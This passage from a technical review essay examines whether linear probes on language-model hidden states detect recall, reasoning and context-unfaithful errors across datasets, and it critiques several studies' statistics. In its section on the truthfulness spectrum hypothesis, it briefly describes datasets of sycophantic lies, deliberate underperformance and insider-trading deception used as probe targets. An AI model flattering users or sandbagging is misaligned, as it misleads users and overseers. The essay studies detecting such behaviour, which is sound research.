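The researchers then compared the probes with a simpler detector, which uses the lowest score (logit) the model gave any token of its exact answer as a rough measure of confidence. In Mistral-7b-instruct, the simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics, while probes trained on those datasets scored 0.85 and 0.92. Probes trained on other datasets seldom did better than the simpler detector.

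However, probes did transfer among trivia, film casts and HotpotQA (a dataset whose questions require combining several facts), and among the tasks that need common sense. Between trivia and mathematics, probes transferred better in one direction, apparently from trivia to mathematics, and Orgad and colleagues don't explain why.

They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than one universal signal. The signal for recalling a fact, for example, would differ from the signal for solving a problem. The comparison with logits supports the narrower claim that most of what the datasets share may already be visible in the model's output confidence. A probe that detected only this shared part could still catch several kinds of error, but it would have no advantage over using the output confidence directly.

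Azizian and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the answer and found a similar pattern. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not well between these and biology questions or math word problems from GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP. When they trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it classified 52% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones as correct on average. In the worst fifth of these tests, it classified at least 69% of the wrong answers as correct.

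The researchers attribute the failures to the directions of the probes, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, meaning a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). But two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so two probes with a similarity of 0.4 are far more similar than chance would typically produce. Unweighted cosines can also understate how similarly two probes rank real cases.

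Azizian and colleagues found that probes with more similar directions transferred better. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC fell. They attribute the drops to the difference in direction, but a correlation can't establish that.

They also trained sparse probes, which use only a small share of the numbers in a hidden state. Most pairs of sparse probes shared less than 15% of these numbers, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. The low overlap seems like weak evidence for separate signals. If many numbers carry overlapping information, small differences in the data determine which ones a sparse probe picks, even when the signal is the same. When Lee and colleagues selected the 20 most useful numbers on five different portions of the same data, only four appeared in all five selections.

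Azizian and colleagues also take a two-dimensional map of the hidden states as evidence that the model's error signal differs between tasks. The states cluster mainly by dataset and only secondarily by whether the answer is right. But they would also cluster by dataset if the model had one signal for the task and a separate error signal shared by all tasks.

### Facts, counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues report the clearest success across kinds of error. They built nine sets of true and false statements, six about cities and three about arithmetic, that take different numbers of steps to check. The city statements include simple facts, negations, pairs of facts, and counts, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany. The arithmetic statements have one, two or three operations. They read the hidden state at the final token in four models with 2 to 9 billion weights.

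In Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored an average of 0.96 on simple facts, negations and pairs of facts. This is evidence that calculation and recall share at least part of their signal of truth.

The failures occurred within each kind of task. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored about 1.0 on such statements but only 0.57 when the list had five cities, even though the subject and sentence form were the same. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the signal was detectable there too.

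Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to count when a list has only two cities, because it can check whether both are in the country. Their results with intermediate lengths support this. Even probes trained on the right length did worse once the list had three cities, and adding a fourth or fifth made little further difference.

Probes are similarly limited in arithmetic. Those trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums, and those trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Some of this may reflect a weak signal in the harder statements, since in one version of the experiment even a probe trained and tested on three-step sums scored only 0.59.

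Whether a probe works on other kinds of sentences can depend on the layer it reads. The truth of simple facts was readable from about layer 4, but the truth of sums only in much later layers. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" almost always rated false negated sentences as more likely to be true than true ones, giving an AUROC near 0. It had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an ordinary sentence true and a negated one false. A probe trained on the same sentences in the middle layers worked on both ordinary and negated sentences.

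The wording of the prompt also changed the direction that a probe learned. The researchers added the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and ended the prompt with "Answer:". For simple facts, probes trained with and without these additions had almost perpendicular directions, although the statements and their labels were identical. A difference in direction is therefore not enough to show that the model has two kinds of truth.

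Asking the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Averaged over three versions of the instruction, scores on facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-step sums, and from a weak score to 0.96 for probes trained on two-step sums. A prefix of unrelated words changed the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer in this way. The benefit varies between models, and in the Gemma models it appeared mainly for probes trained on counting and tested on simple facts.

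Detectors may therefore sometimes fail to transfer because the prompt doesn't require the model to evaluate the statement. But these results are about whether statements are true, not whether the model's own answers are correct.

### Does the point of reading explain the conflict?

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (Obeso and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest apparent exception for a model's own answers. Its probes were trained, using only entity labels, to flag invented entities such as names and citations while the model wrote long answers. They also flagged wrong answers to mathematics problems.

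This seems to conflict with the GSM8K result of Cencerrado and colleagues. An obvious possible explanation is that the detectors read the model's internal state at different points, since Orgad and colleagues detected errors in mathematics much better at the answer than at the end of the question.

But the point of reading can't explain all the results:

- Before the answer, trivia probes fail on GSM8K but work on simple sums.
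- After the answer, the probes of Azizian and colleagues still transfer poorly between general knowledge and word problems.
- While the model is writing, the entity probes do catch mathematical errors.

Reading later probably helps a probe catch errors that arise during the writing, but it does not guarantee transfer. The training data may also matter. Long answers contain many sorts of names, dates and claims in varied sentences, so a probe trained on them is less likely to rely on a quirk of one question format. This is a guess, since the studies also used different models, labels and mathematics problems. To test the effect of reading later directly, one could train two probes on the same trivia with the same model, one reading before the answer and one after it, and apply both to the same written solutions.

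The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* transfer among reasoning tasks, but they predict whether a hidden state is useful rather than whether an answer is wrong. This result therefore also leaves open whether a detector trained on one kind of error catches the others.

### From facts to supplied text

There is less evidence on whether detectors transfer between recall errors and departures from a given text. Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using three datasets of right and wrong answers. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, while HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial contain conversations in which the replies should agree with given information. They ran these existing answers through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B rather than having the models generate their own.

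Probes trained and tested on the same collection had an average AUROC of 0.95. The researchers then computed, for each collection, the direction from the average hidden state of right answers to the average hidden state of wrong ones:

δ = μ(wrong) − μ(right)

The cosine similarity between the δs of different collections averaged only 0.12. Lee and colleagues infer that different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of a context, have different directions in the model.

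They considered whether the collections differ only in format. To test this, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question and computed δ for each. The cosine similarity between the two δs was 0.85, about seven times as high as between collections. They take this as evidence that the type of hallucination matters more than artefacts of the data.

I don't think the inference works, and this can be seen from the design alone.

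The two halves differ only in the category of question. They have the same format, the same kind of prompt and the same source of wrong answers, so comparing them can't show how much a change of format would matter. The high figure shows that probes for different topics within TruthfulQA are similar, but it doesn't explain why probes for different collections differ.

The study's figures also count against the explanation based on error type. If that explanation were right, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial should be the most similar pair, because both contain conversations whose replies should match given information. They are instead the least similar, with cosines of 0.08–0.10 across the three models, while each has a cosine of 0.11–0.15 with TruthfulQA.

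How the datasets were made might explain this. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the false replies, while in FaithDial, people edited unfaithful replies into faithful ones. A probe could pick up traces of machine writing in one and human editing in the other. Length alone gives an AUROC of only 0.51–0.61, so it is not the main cue, but the probe could still rely on other differences in style.

The comparison of directions also covers only part of the signal. A detector that uses δ alone scored 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a full linear probe. Lee and colleagues stress that removing δ from the hidden states reduces detection to chance, but this doesn't show that δ contains everything two collections might share. The drop follows mathematically from giving the two groups the same average, because the best-fitting logistic probe then gives every dimension a weight of zero.

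Lee and colleagues next adapted probes in Mistral-7B to a new collection, using 500 labelled examples from that collection. The adapted probes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on the new collection. The researchers describe this as a rapid recovery, but 0.70 is less than halfway from guessing to the full score.

Detectors transferred between facts and conversations at least as well as between the two sets of conversations. The four tests between TruthfulQA and a conversation set averaged 0.71, and the two tests between the conversation sets averaged 0.69. If the kind of error were the main obstacle to transfer, the first average should be clearly lower.

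In a small pilot experiment, Lee and colleagues took the δ from supplied answers to TruthfulQA and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to the same 817 questions. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.48, and the cosine similarity between the δ from the supplied answers and the δ from the model's own answers was −0.10. Although the benchmark and model were the same, the two directions were no more similar than directions from different collections.

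This result comes from one model and tests only δ, so a full probe might have transferred better. It is also consistent with the general difference between whether a statement is true and whether an answer is correct. Still, it shows that low cosine similarity and failed transfer can occur without any change from recall errors to context-unfaithful ones.

Orgad and colleagues provide a better comparison because they test HotpotQA both with and without its supporting documents. The questions are the same, but the model must rely on stored facts in one version and can use the text in the other. In Mistral-7b-instruct, probes trained and tested on the same version scored 0.85 without documents and 0.75 with them. Orgad and colleagues list HotpotQA without documents, but not the version with them, among the factual datasets between which probes transferred. This hints at a real difference between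 recalling facts and using a text, although adding documents also makes the prompt much longer.

Azizian and colleagues found good transfer between TriviaQA and other general-knowledge questions, but it is unclear whether this was transfer across kinds of error. They describe TriviaQA as a reading task with a supplied context in one place and as factual recall in another. If the prompts didn't contain a context, the detector transferred only within recall.

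### The kind of error rarely changes alone

Word problems differ from trivia in subject, question length and the form of the answer, which is a number instead of a name. They may also be harder, and the model may write several lines before it answers. Any of these differences could cause a drop in AUROC.

Several differences between datasets can reduce transfer even when the kind of error stays the same. Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer between biology questions and general trivia, though both depend largely on stored facts. Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on each of their smaller factual datasets, including two that both test recall of a country, one about where a city is and the other about who won a medal. Most of the probes' directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cities and birth years as the main exception.

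Format has a similar effect on the detection of reasoning errors. Changing only the layout sharply lowered the GSM8K score of Sun, Dong and colleagues' classifier.

A fair test would therefore need to control for subject and format, and company reports like that of Parna Optics could provide this control. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on questions that ask the model to recall numbers about companies, then tests it on two new sets of questions. The first set asks the model to recall numbers about cities, which changes the subject but not the kind of error. The second asks it to add up figures in a company report, which changes the kind of error while the subject is still companies and the answers are still numbers.

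Suppose, using invented numbers, that AUROC is 0.85 on the original questions and 0.70 on the questions about cities. If it is also about 0.70 on the sums, the drop is no larger than the one caused by a change of subject, so it gives no special reason to think that reasoning errors have their own signal. If AUROC on the sums falls to 0.55, the kind of error probably matters in its own right. A third set of questions, asking for figures stated in the report, would extend the test to context-unfaithful errors. The memory questions should then come with an irrelevant report of similar length, so that prompt length alone does not distinguish the two sets.

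Each set would also need a probe trained on that set, to show how much signal there is to detect. Without it, a score of 0.55 on sums could mean that the signal lies in another direction or that the hidden states at that token contain hardly any signal. The GSM8K result is similarly ambiguous, because even the probes trained on GSM8K did little better than guessing.

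## Does failed transfer show that there is no common signal?

When a probe trained on one kind of error fails on another, the model may still have a signal common to both. The probe can also learn quirks of its training data, such as wrong answers being longer than right ones, and these can mislead it on new data enough to cancel out whatever it learned about errors in general.

One remedy is to train a single probe on several kinds of data, so that the quirks of any one dataset affect it less. These pooled probes often do well where probes trained on one kind of data fail. Several researchers conclude from this that a common signal exists, but a pooled probe can also succeed by combining unrelated signals.

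### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues make the strongest case for a common signal. In their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis (February 2026), they propose that a model has some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in several and some that work in only one. Under this hypothesis, a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these directions.

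They tested the hypothesis mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with ten datasets. Five of these cover different types of truth:

| Type of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Captain America is Steve Rogers | Captain America is Tony Stark |
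| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Another language model wrote most of these claims. The researchers presented each one as Llama's reply to a user and averaged the hidden states over the reply.

Two more datasets cover lying. In the one on sycophantic lies, the model answers science and mathematics questions, then answers them again after a supposed expert has stated an answer. A case counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert states the model's original answer and the model keeps it. In the dataset on expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. The last three datasets come from earlier work on deception and cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance and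 role-play.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes for the five types of truth also worked well on each other's domains. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on all ten datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, although training on single domains did not reveal it.

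The transfer among the five types is good evidence of a common signal for statement truth, because each probe was trained on only one of them. Some of the transfer may come from wording. The researchers made some false claims by adding "not" to true ones, so the word tends to mark falsehood in four of the five types. This can't explain all of the transfer, because the ethical examples come from a different source and use "not" in both right and wrong verdicts.

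The pooled probe's success on inverted lies is harder to interpret. A direction that represented only truth would rank them backwards, because the true statements are the lies. The pooled direction must therefore represent something else as well, perhaps whether a statement fits what the prompt asked for.

How well probes transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on the four types other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the versions trained as chat assistants, they scored 0.62 and 0.59 respectively. A weak transfer score can therefore partly reflect later training that moved two signals apart.

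### Does the angle between probes explain the failures?

Ying and colleagues explain the pattern of transfer by the angle between probe directions. They measure it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity, the cosine weighted by the data's covariance:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here u is the direction of a probe trained on one dataset, v is the direction of a probe trained on the test dataset, and Σ is the test data's covariance matrix. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

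The close fit is less surprising than it looks. The numerator, uᵀΣv, is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. The probe trained on the test dataset separates its classes almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores will also separate them well.

The researchers' own simulations support this reading. When they generated artificial data from five kinds of distribution, without using a language model, the measure still accounted for at least 95% of the variation in AUROC. The fit therefore seems to be a general property of linear probes rather than a discovery about truth in language models.

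It weakens Azizian and colleagues' explanation for failed transfer, which is based on ordinary cosines. But the measure can't show why two probes disagree, or whether a third direction would work for both.

### Training on several datasets at once

Better evidence comes from pooled probes tested on data that they have not seen. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used four collections of right and wrong answers: TruthfulQA, the science questions of SciQ, the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA, and FEVER, which contains factual claims to verify. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and on three collections together, always leaving out the one used for testing. These are average AUROCs on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER:

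| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on the three collections not used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the five newer models, the gain is strong evidence that the collections share a signal which TruthfulQA alone does not reveal. If each collection had a separate signal, adding two others to the training data would not help with the one left out.

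The three GPT-2 models hardly gained. GPT-2 should also be able to represent an obvious cue in the wording, so the shared signal is less likely to be such a cue. But the GPT-2 models are smaller and have no instruction training, and Cho and colleagues can't tell which of these differences matters.

Cho and colleagues left a fifth collection, HaluEval, out of these averages because probes trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.18–0.47 on it. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98–0.99. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 in absolute value, and Cho and colleagues call them essentially orthogonal. But if the noise is equal in all directions, orthogonal directions should give a transfer score of about 0.5. A transfer score of 0.18 would require a cosine of about −0.4, given that probes trained on HaluEval score 0.99 on it. The ordinary cosine is therefore misleading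 here too, and the two probes partly reverse each other's rankings.

HaluEval would also have been the most informative collection to leave out of training. Its items include a passage as well as a question and an answer, so it comes closest to testing departures from a given text.

In an earlier study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) assembled far more data, with 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained probes on 14 of the tasks and tested them on the other three: questions answered from memory, summaries and sentence completion. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 51–54% accurate on these three tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on the pooled data from the 14 tasks were 69–70% accurate in Llama-2-7B and up to 77% in Mistral-7B.

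The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if each dataset has its own quirks and pooling averages them out.

However, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for many of the datasets, while the right answers came from the original collection. A pooled probe could therefore learn to recognise GPT-4's style and use it on new tasks. This can't explain all of the results, because SciQ and the sentence-completion sets came with their own wrong answers, and Mistral-7B's best probe was still 69–87% accurate on them.

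The probe's advantage over simply asking the model whether the answer was correct also varied. In Mistral-7B, the probe reached 77% and asking reached 59%, while in Llama-2-13B the best probe reached 74% and asking reached 73%.

### Does the shared signal need many dimensions?

Bhandari and colleagues trained only on trivia and used their appended "True" and "False" verdicts to try to remove the quirks. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a small neural network trained this way scored 0.74 on HaluEval questions without their passages and 0.65 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. A network trained in the ordinary way, to label the answer right or wrong, scored 0.65 and 0.54. Yet the ordinary network did slightly better on trivia (0.77 against 0.76), so the probe that does best on the kind of data it was trained on may not transfer best.

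The two networks also read different tokens. The balanced design stops a linear probe from using answer length, but a neural network can combine length with the verdict and learn, for example, that "True" is usually right after a short answer and "False" after a long one. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks might still depend on such cues.

They then tested how many dimensions the signal needs. They kept only the *k* directions that capture most of the trivia data and retrained the network on those. These are the AUROCs for Gemma-2-2b-it:

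| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,304 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 256 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Not significant |

Bhandari and colleagues infer that transfer to obscure subjects relies on a signal with many more dimensions than tests on trivia suggest. But their method ranks directions by how much of the trivia data they capture, whether or not they relate to errors. A single useful direction could rank 200th, and the network would lose it if they kept fewer than 200.

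Cho and colleagues' results suggest that something like this may happen. They selected the directions that vary most closely with whether an answer is labelled right or wrong, and found that five were enough. With Qwen2-7B, reducing the hidden states to these five improved transfer from TruthfulQA, raising the score on SciQ from 0.50 to 0.64 and on CommonsenseQA from 0.47 to 0.61. The datasets and probes differ, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the shared signal may lie in a few dimensions and be easy to overlook, rather than being spread over hundreds.

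### How a pooled probe can work with nothing in common

Suppose recall errors shift the average hidden state by 2 along one axis, and departures from a given text shift it by 2 along a perpendicular axis. Also suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. When a probe's average scores for right and wrong cases are *d* standard deviations apart, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

A probe for recall errors has d = 2 on recall errors, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1.41) = 0.92. On context-unfaithful errors it has d = 0 and an AUROC of 0.50. The best single direction for the pooled data lies at 45 degrees to each of the two axes, so it has d = 2/√2 = 1.41 on either kind of error. Its AUROC is therefore Φ(1) = 0.84 on both kinds, although the two signals have nothing in common.

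The same numbers can arise when there is a common signal. Suppose every error shifts the hidden state by 1.41 along a common axis, but wrong answers also differ in length between the datasets. In the recall data they are longer, which adds a shift of 1.41 along an answer-length axis. In the context data they are shorter, which adds −1.41. The two total shifts again have a magnitude of 2 and are perpendicular. This is the first picture rotated by 45 degrees, so every test on these two datasets must give the same result in both cases.

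Testing the pooled probe on a third kind of error distinguishes the two cases. The probe was trained only on recall and context-unfaithful errors. The table gives each shift as three numbers, one for each axis.

| | Separate signals | Common signal plus quirks |
|---|---|---|
| Shift for recall errors | (2, 0, 0) | (1.41, 1.41, 0) |
| Shift for context-unfaithful errors | (0, 2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0) |
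| Shift for reasoning errors | (0, 0, 2) | (1.41, 0, 1.41) |
| Recall probe on recall errors | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recall probe on context-unfaithful errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pooled probe on either kind | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Pooled probe on reasoning errors | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A pooled probe can combine separate signals without dropping from 0.92 to 0.84 if the noise is not equal in all directions. With equal noise, the drop grows with the number of kinds of error, and a pooled probe would score 0.74 for five perpendicular shifts of 2 and 0.67 for ten. But if activations hardly vary along the axis for context-unfaithful errors while the model answers from memory, that axis adds almost no noise to the pooled probe's scores on recall errors. In the extreme case, the probe keeps 0.92 on every kind of error it was trained on and still scores 0.50 on a new one. So the high scores of Ying and colleagues'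 pooled probe don't rule out that it adds up separate signals for ordinary truth and the two kinds of lying.

Something like the reversing quirk occurs in real data. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared ordinary and negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to ordinary statements scored 0.98 on new ordinary statements but only 0.08 on negated ones. The average of that direction and one fitted to negated statements scored 0.95 on the negated statements. Transfer therefore failed almost completely even though there was a direction that handled negated statements well, but fitting that direction required both kinds of statement.

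A single axis can also be inadequate for mixed data. Vicidomini fitted an axis to the main difference between matched true and false sentences and compared it with an ordinary linear probe. On one collection of facts, the axis scored 0.79 and the probe 0.85. On a mixture of that collection and TruthfulQA, the axis scored 0.64 and the probe 0.84. He concludes that the truth direction changes with the material. The probe is also a single direction, but it can be a weighted sum of several, as the pooled probe in the example is.

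### What erasure and steering add

Ying and colleagues also tried to isolate general and specific directions by erasing them. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction v from every hidden state h by computing

new h = h − (v·h)v, where |v| = 1

and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions that worked in every domain. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on insider trading. They then removed these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and trained probes on one domain at a time. These were accurate on their own domain and mostly near chance on the others.

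This result can also arise in data without any common signal. Suppose ten kinds of error have perpendicular shifts of 2 and equal noise, so that they share nothing. The pooled probe scores 0.67 on all ten. After its direction is removed, a probe for one kind scores 0.91 on its own kind and 0.44 on the rest. The procedure has then found one "general" direction and ten "specific" ones.

In a second test, the researchers removed all linearly readable information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for other types still worked perfectly on their own domains but now transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that different groups of domains share different directions. A mathematical model fitted to the scores also assigned most of the signal to directions shared by three to six domains. However, the fitting method favoured sharing, because it penalised the total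 number of dimensions and counted each shared dimension only once.

Steering, which means adding a direction to the model's computation as it works, tests whether the direction affects answers. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured

difference = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

with and without the added direction. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. They correspond to raising the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% and lowering it by about 7%. There was almost no effect on questions where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer.

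Ying and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that general directions are "superpositions of domain-specific ones" and only the specific ones affect the output. This would match the two-axis example. But a mixture should still help somewhat, since part of it points the right way. The effect can be negative only if some component does harm. The direction for sycophantic lies is a likely candidate, because adding it alone lowered the difference even more than adding the general direction did.

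Cho and colleagues' results fit this account. They steered Qwen2-7B along a direction learned from TruthfulQA and tested the model on other TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 61% at one extreme of steering and 52% at the other, while a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. Because the direction was learned and tested on the same dataset, the experiment does not show whether a pooled direction would work as well.

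Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what a probe can read from it, whether or not the model uses it. By that definition, a direction that works in every domain is general even if it is a sum of unrelated parts. General directions could therefore exist, as they claim, even if there is no common signal in the stronger sense.

### Has anyone held out a whole kind of error?

A pooled probe has to succeed on a kind of error that was absent from its training before it counts as evidence for a common signal across kinds. The pooled studies left out less than that:

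| Study | What the pooled probe had not seen | Result on the unseen data | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Only new examples from the same ten domains | About as good as the best individual probes | Mostly supplied statements |
| Cho and colleagues | One collection of knowledge questions | AUROC 0.73–0.91 in the five newer models | Supplied answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Three tasks | 69–77% accuracy | Supplied answers |

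Liu and colleagues come closest to testing transfer to a new kind of error, because summaries depend on a given text and questions answered from memory do not. But their training tasks included descriptions of structured data in which they had replaced some details with false ones. They had therefore trained the probe on departures from given information before testing it on false summaries, which were a new task but not a new kind of error.

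In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used the right design at a smaller scale. They gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-turn arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. The wrong answer was off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, based on the wrong percentage or the result of the wrong operation. A probe trained on four of these error types detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, whichever type was left out.

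All five are arithmetic errors generated by a program. When Goel and colleagues used their probes to predict whether the inserted error would make the model's final answer wrong, AUROC was only 0.47–0.53. Most of the detection signal appeared after a single layer, whereas *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* found that sums could be predicted only from much deeper layers. The probes may partly detect numbers that look out of place in the problem, which would not require the model to check the arithmetic.

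Ying and colleagues' ten datasets don't represent recall, reasoning and context-unfaithful errors either. Their five types of truth are kinds of statement written for the model to read. The datasets in which the model writes its own replies test for dishonesty. A model that gives up a correct answer to please a user, for example, hasn't misremembered or miscalculated anything. Bhandari and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, but all their questions test recall.

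Researchers could run the missing test by collecting a model's own errors of all three kinds, training a pooled probe on two kinds and testing it on the third, holding out each kind in turn. The errors of each kind should come from many datasets with different formats, because dataset quirks cancel out only if they vary between datasets. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples from each dataset might be enough. The test would again need a probe trained on the held-out kind for comparison.

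A clear success in all three rotations would be hard to explain as a sum of separate signals. A failure would be less informative, because two kinds of error may be too few to isolate a common direction, and because a small increase in difficulty can make a probe fail even within arithmetic or counting, as Poulis and colleagues found.

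## Does the signal track correctness or something that goes with it?

Wrong answers are more common when a question is hard, its subject is obscure or the model is uncertain between several answers. A probe that responds to any of these will predict errors better than chance, even if it contains no information about whether a particular answer is right. Uncertainty could therefore produce a signal common to all three error types, while obscurity would mostly mark recall errors.

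### Four other things a probe might respond to

Each explanation predicts that a probe will catch some errors of each kind and miss others:

| What the probe responds to | Recall errors | Reasoning errors | Context-unfaithful errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Catches errors about obscure details, misses slips on easy facts | Catches errors in long problems, misses a dropped carry in an easy sum | Catches errors on long or confusing documents, misses a misquoted headcount |
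| Confidence or consistency | Catches guesses, misses errors that come back in every sample | Catches steps on which repeated attempts disagree | Catches details on which the model wavers, misses those it firmly takes from memory |
| Familiarity of the subject | Catches errors about little-known people, misses those about famous ones | Catches almost nothing, since the numbers in a sum are not obscure | Catches little, and may flag a correct summary about an unknown company |
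| Surface features of the data | Works on its own dataset, unpredictable elsewhere | Same | Same |
| Correctness | Catches confident errors too | Catches confident errors too | Catches confident errors too |

These explanations can be tested because they involve different sources of information. Difficulty is a property of the question, so it should be detectable in another model's hidden states, and it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Consistency and familiarity depend on what a particular model has learned. Surface features should be detectable by a classifier that is given only the text.

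### A model's own hidden states against another model's

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared a model's own hidden states with those of other models as predictors of whether that model would answer correctly. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from three factual datasets (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA without its documents) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K, which has grade-school problems). To predict each model's correctness, they trained a self-probe on its own hidden states at the end of the question and external probes on the other models' hidden states for the same question.

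On the full test sets, the self-probes had no advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, they did no better than the best external probe for two of the three models. This suggests that probes mostly detect how hard a question is.

However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's hidden states that perfectly predicted whether Gemma would be right would therefore also be right about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, even if it contained no information about Llama. This agreement can hide information that only a model's own states contain, which Ashuach and colleagues call privileged knowledge.

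To remove this effect, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model of a pair got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. It still had no advantage in mathematics. The results were similar when they replaced the linear probes with small neural networks.

The factual advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5%, apparently as a share of the gap between the external probe's score and a perfect score. When they added the larger Qwen3-32B as a source of external probes, the three models' advantage was 0.015–0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and 0.030–0.081 at the best layers. The reported shares imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50–0.59 on these questions, so even a model's own hidden states contained little usable information about them.

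The comparison also puts the external probes at a disadvantage. A probe that has learned to use Gemma's chances of success as a stand-in for Llama's will rank the disagreement questions backwards, because Gemma is right exactly where Llama is wrong. A fairer comparison would use a third model whose answers were not used to choose the questions. Still, this disadvantage probably arises only if Gemma's hidden states contain something specific to Gemma, so some privileged knowledge seems to exist.

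The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, appeared around layers 10–15 and grew from there, as one would expect if the privileged knowledge comes from looking up a stored fact. There was no such pattern in mathematics. On GSM1K, the external probes did better at most depths, though each disagreement subset had only 142–216 questions.

The difference between facts and mathematics suggests that recall errors have a component that reasoning errors lack. Before the model answers, a recall probe can rely partly on whether that particular model has stored the fact. No equivalent appeared for mathematics. What the two kinds of error share before the answer is therefore probably something any model can detect from the question, such as its difficulty, rather than a signal of error.

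Timing could also explain the asymmetry. The models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working on the mathematics problems but at most 32 tokens on the factual questions. At the end of a mathematics question, the model has usually not made the faulty step yet, so reasoning errors could still leave a privileged trace once they occur. The study did not include context-unfaithful errors, but the earlier comparisons with observer models also found no clear advantage for the generator's own states.

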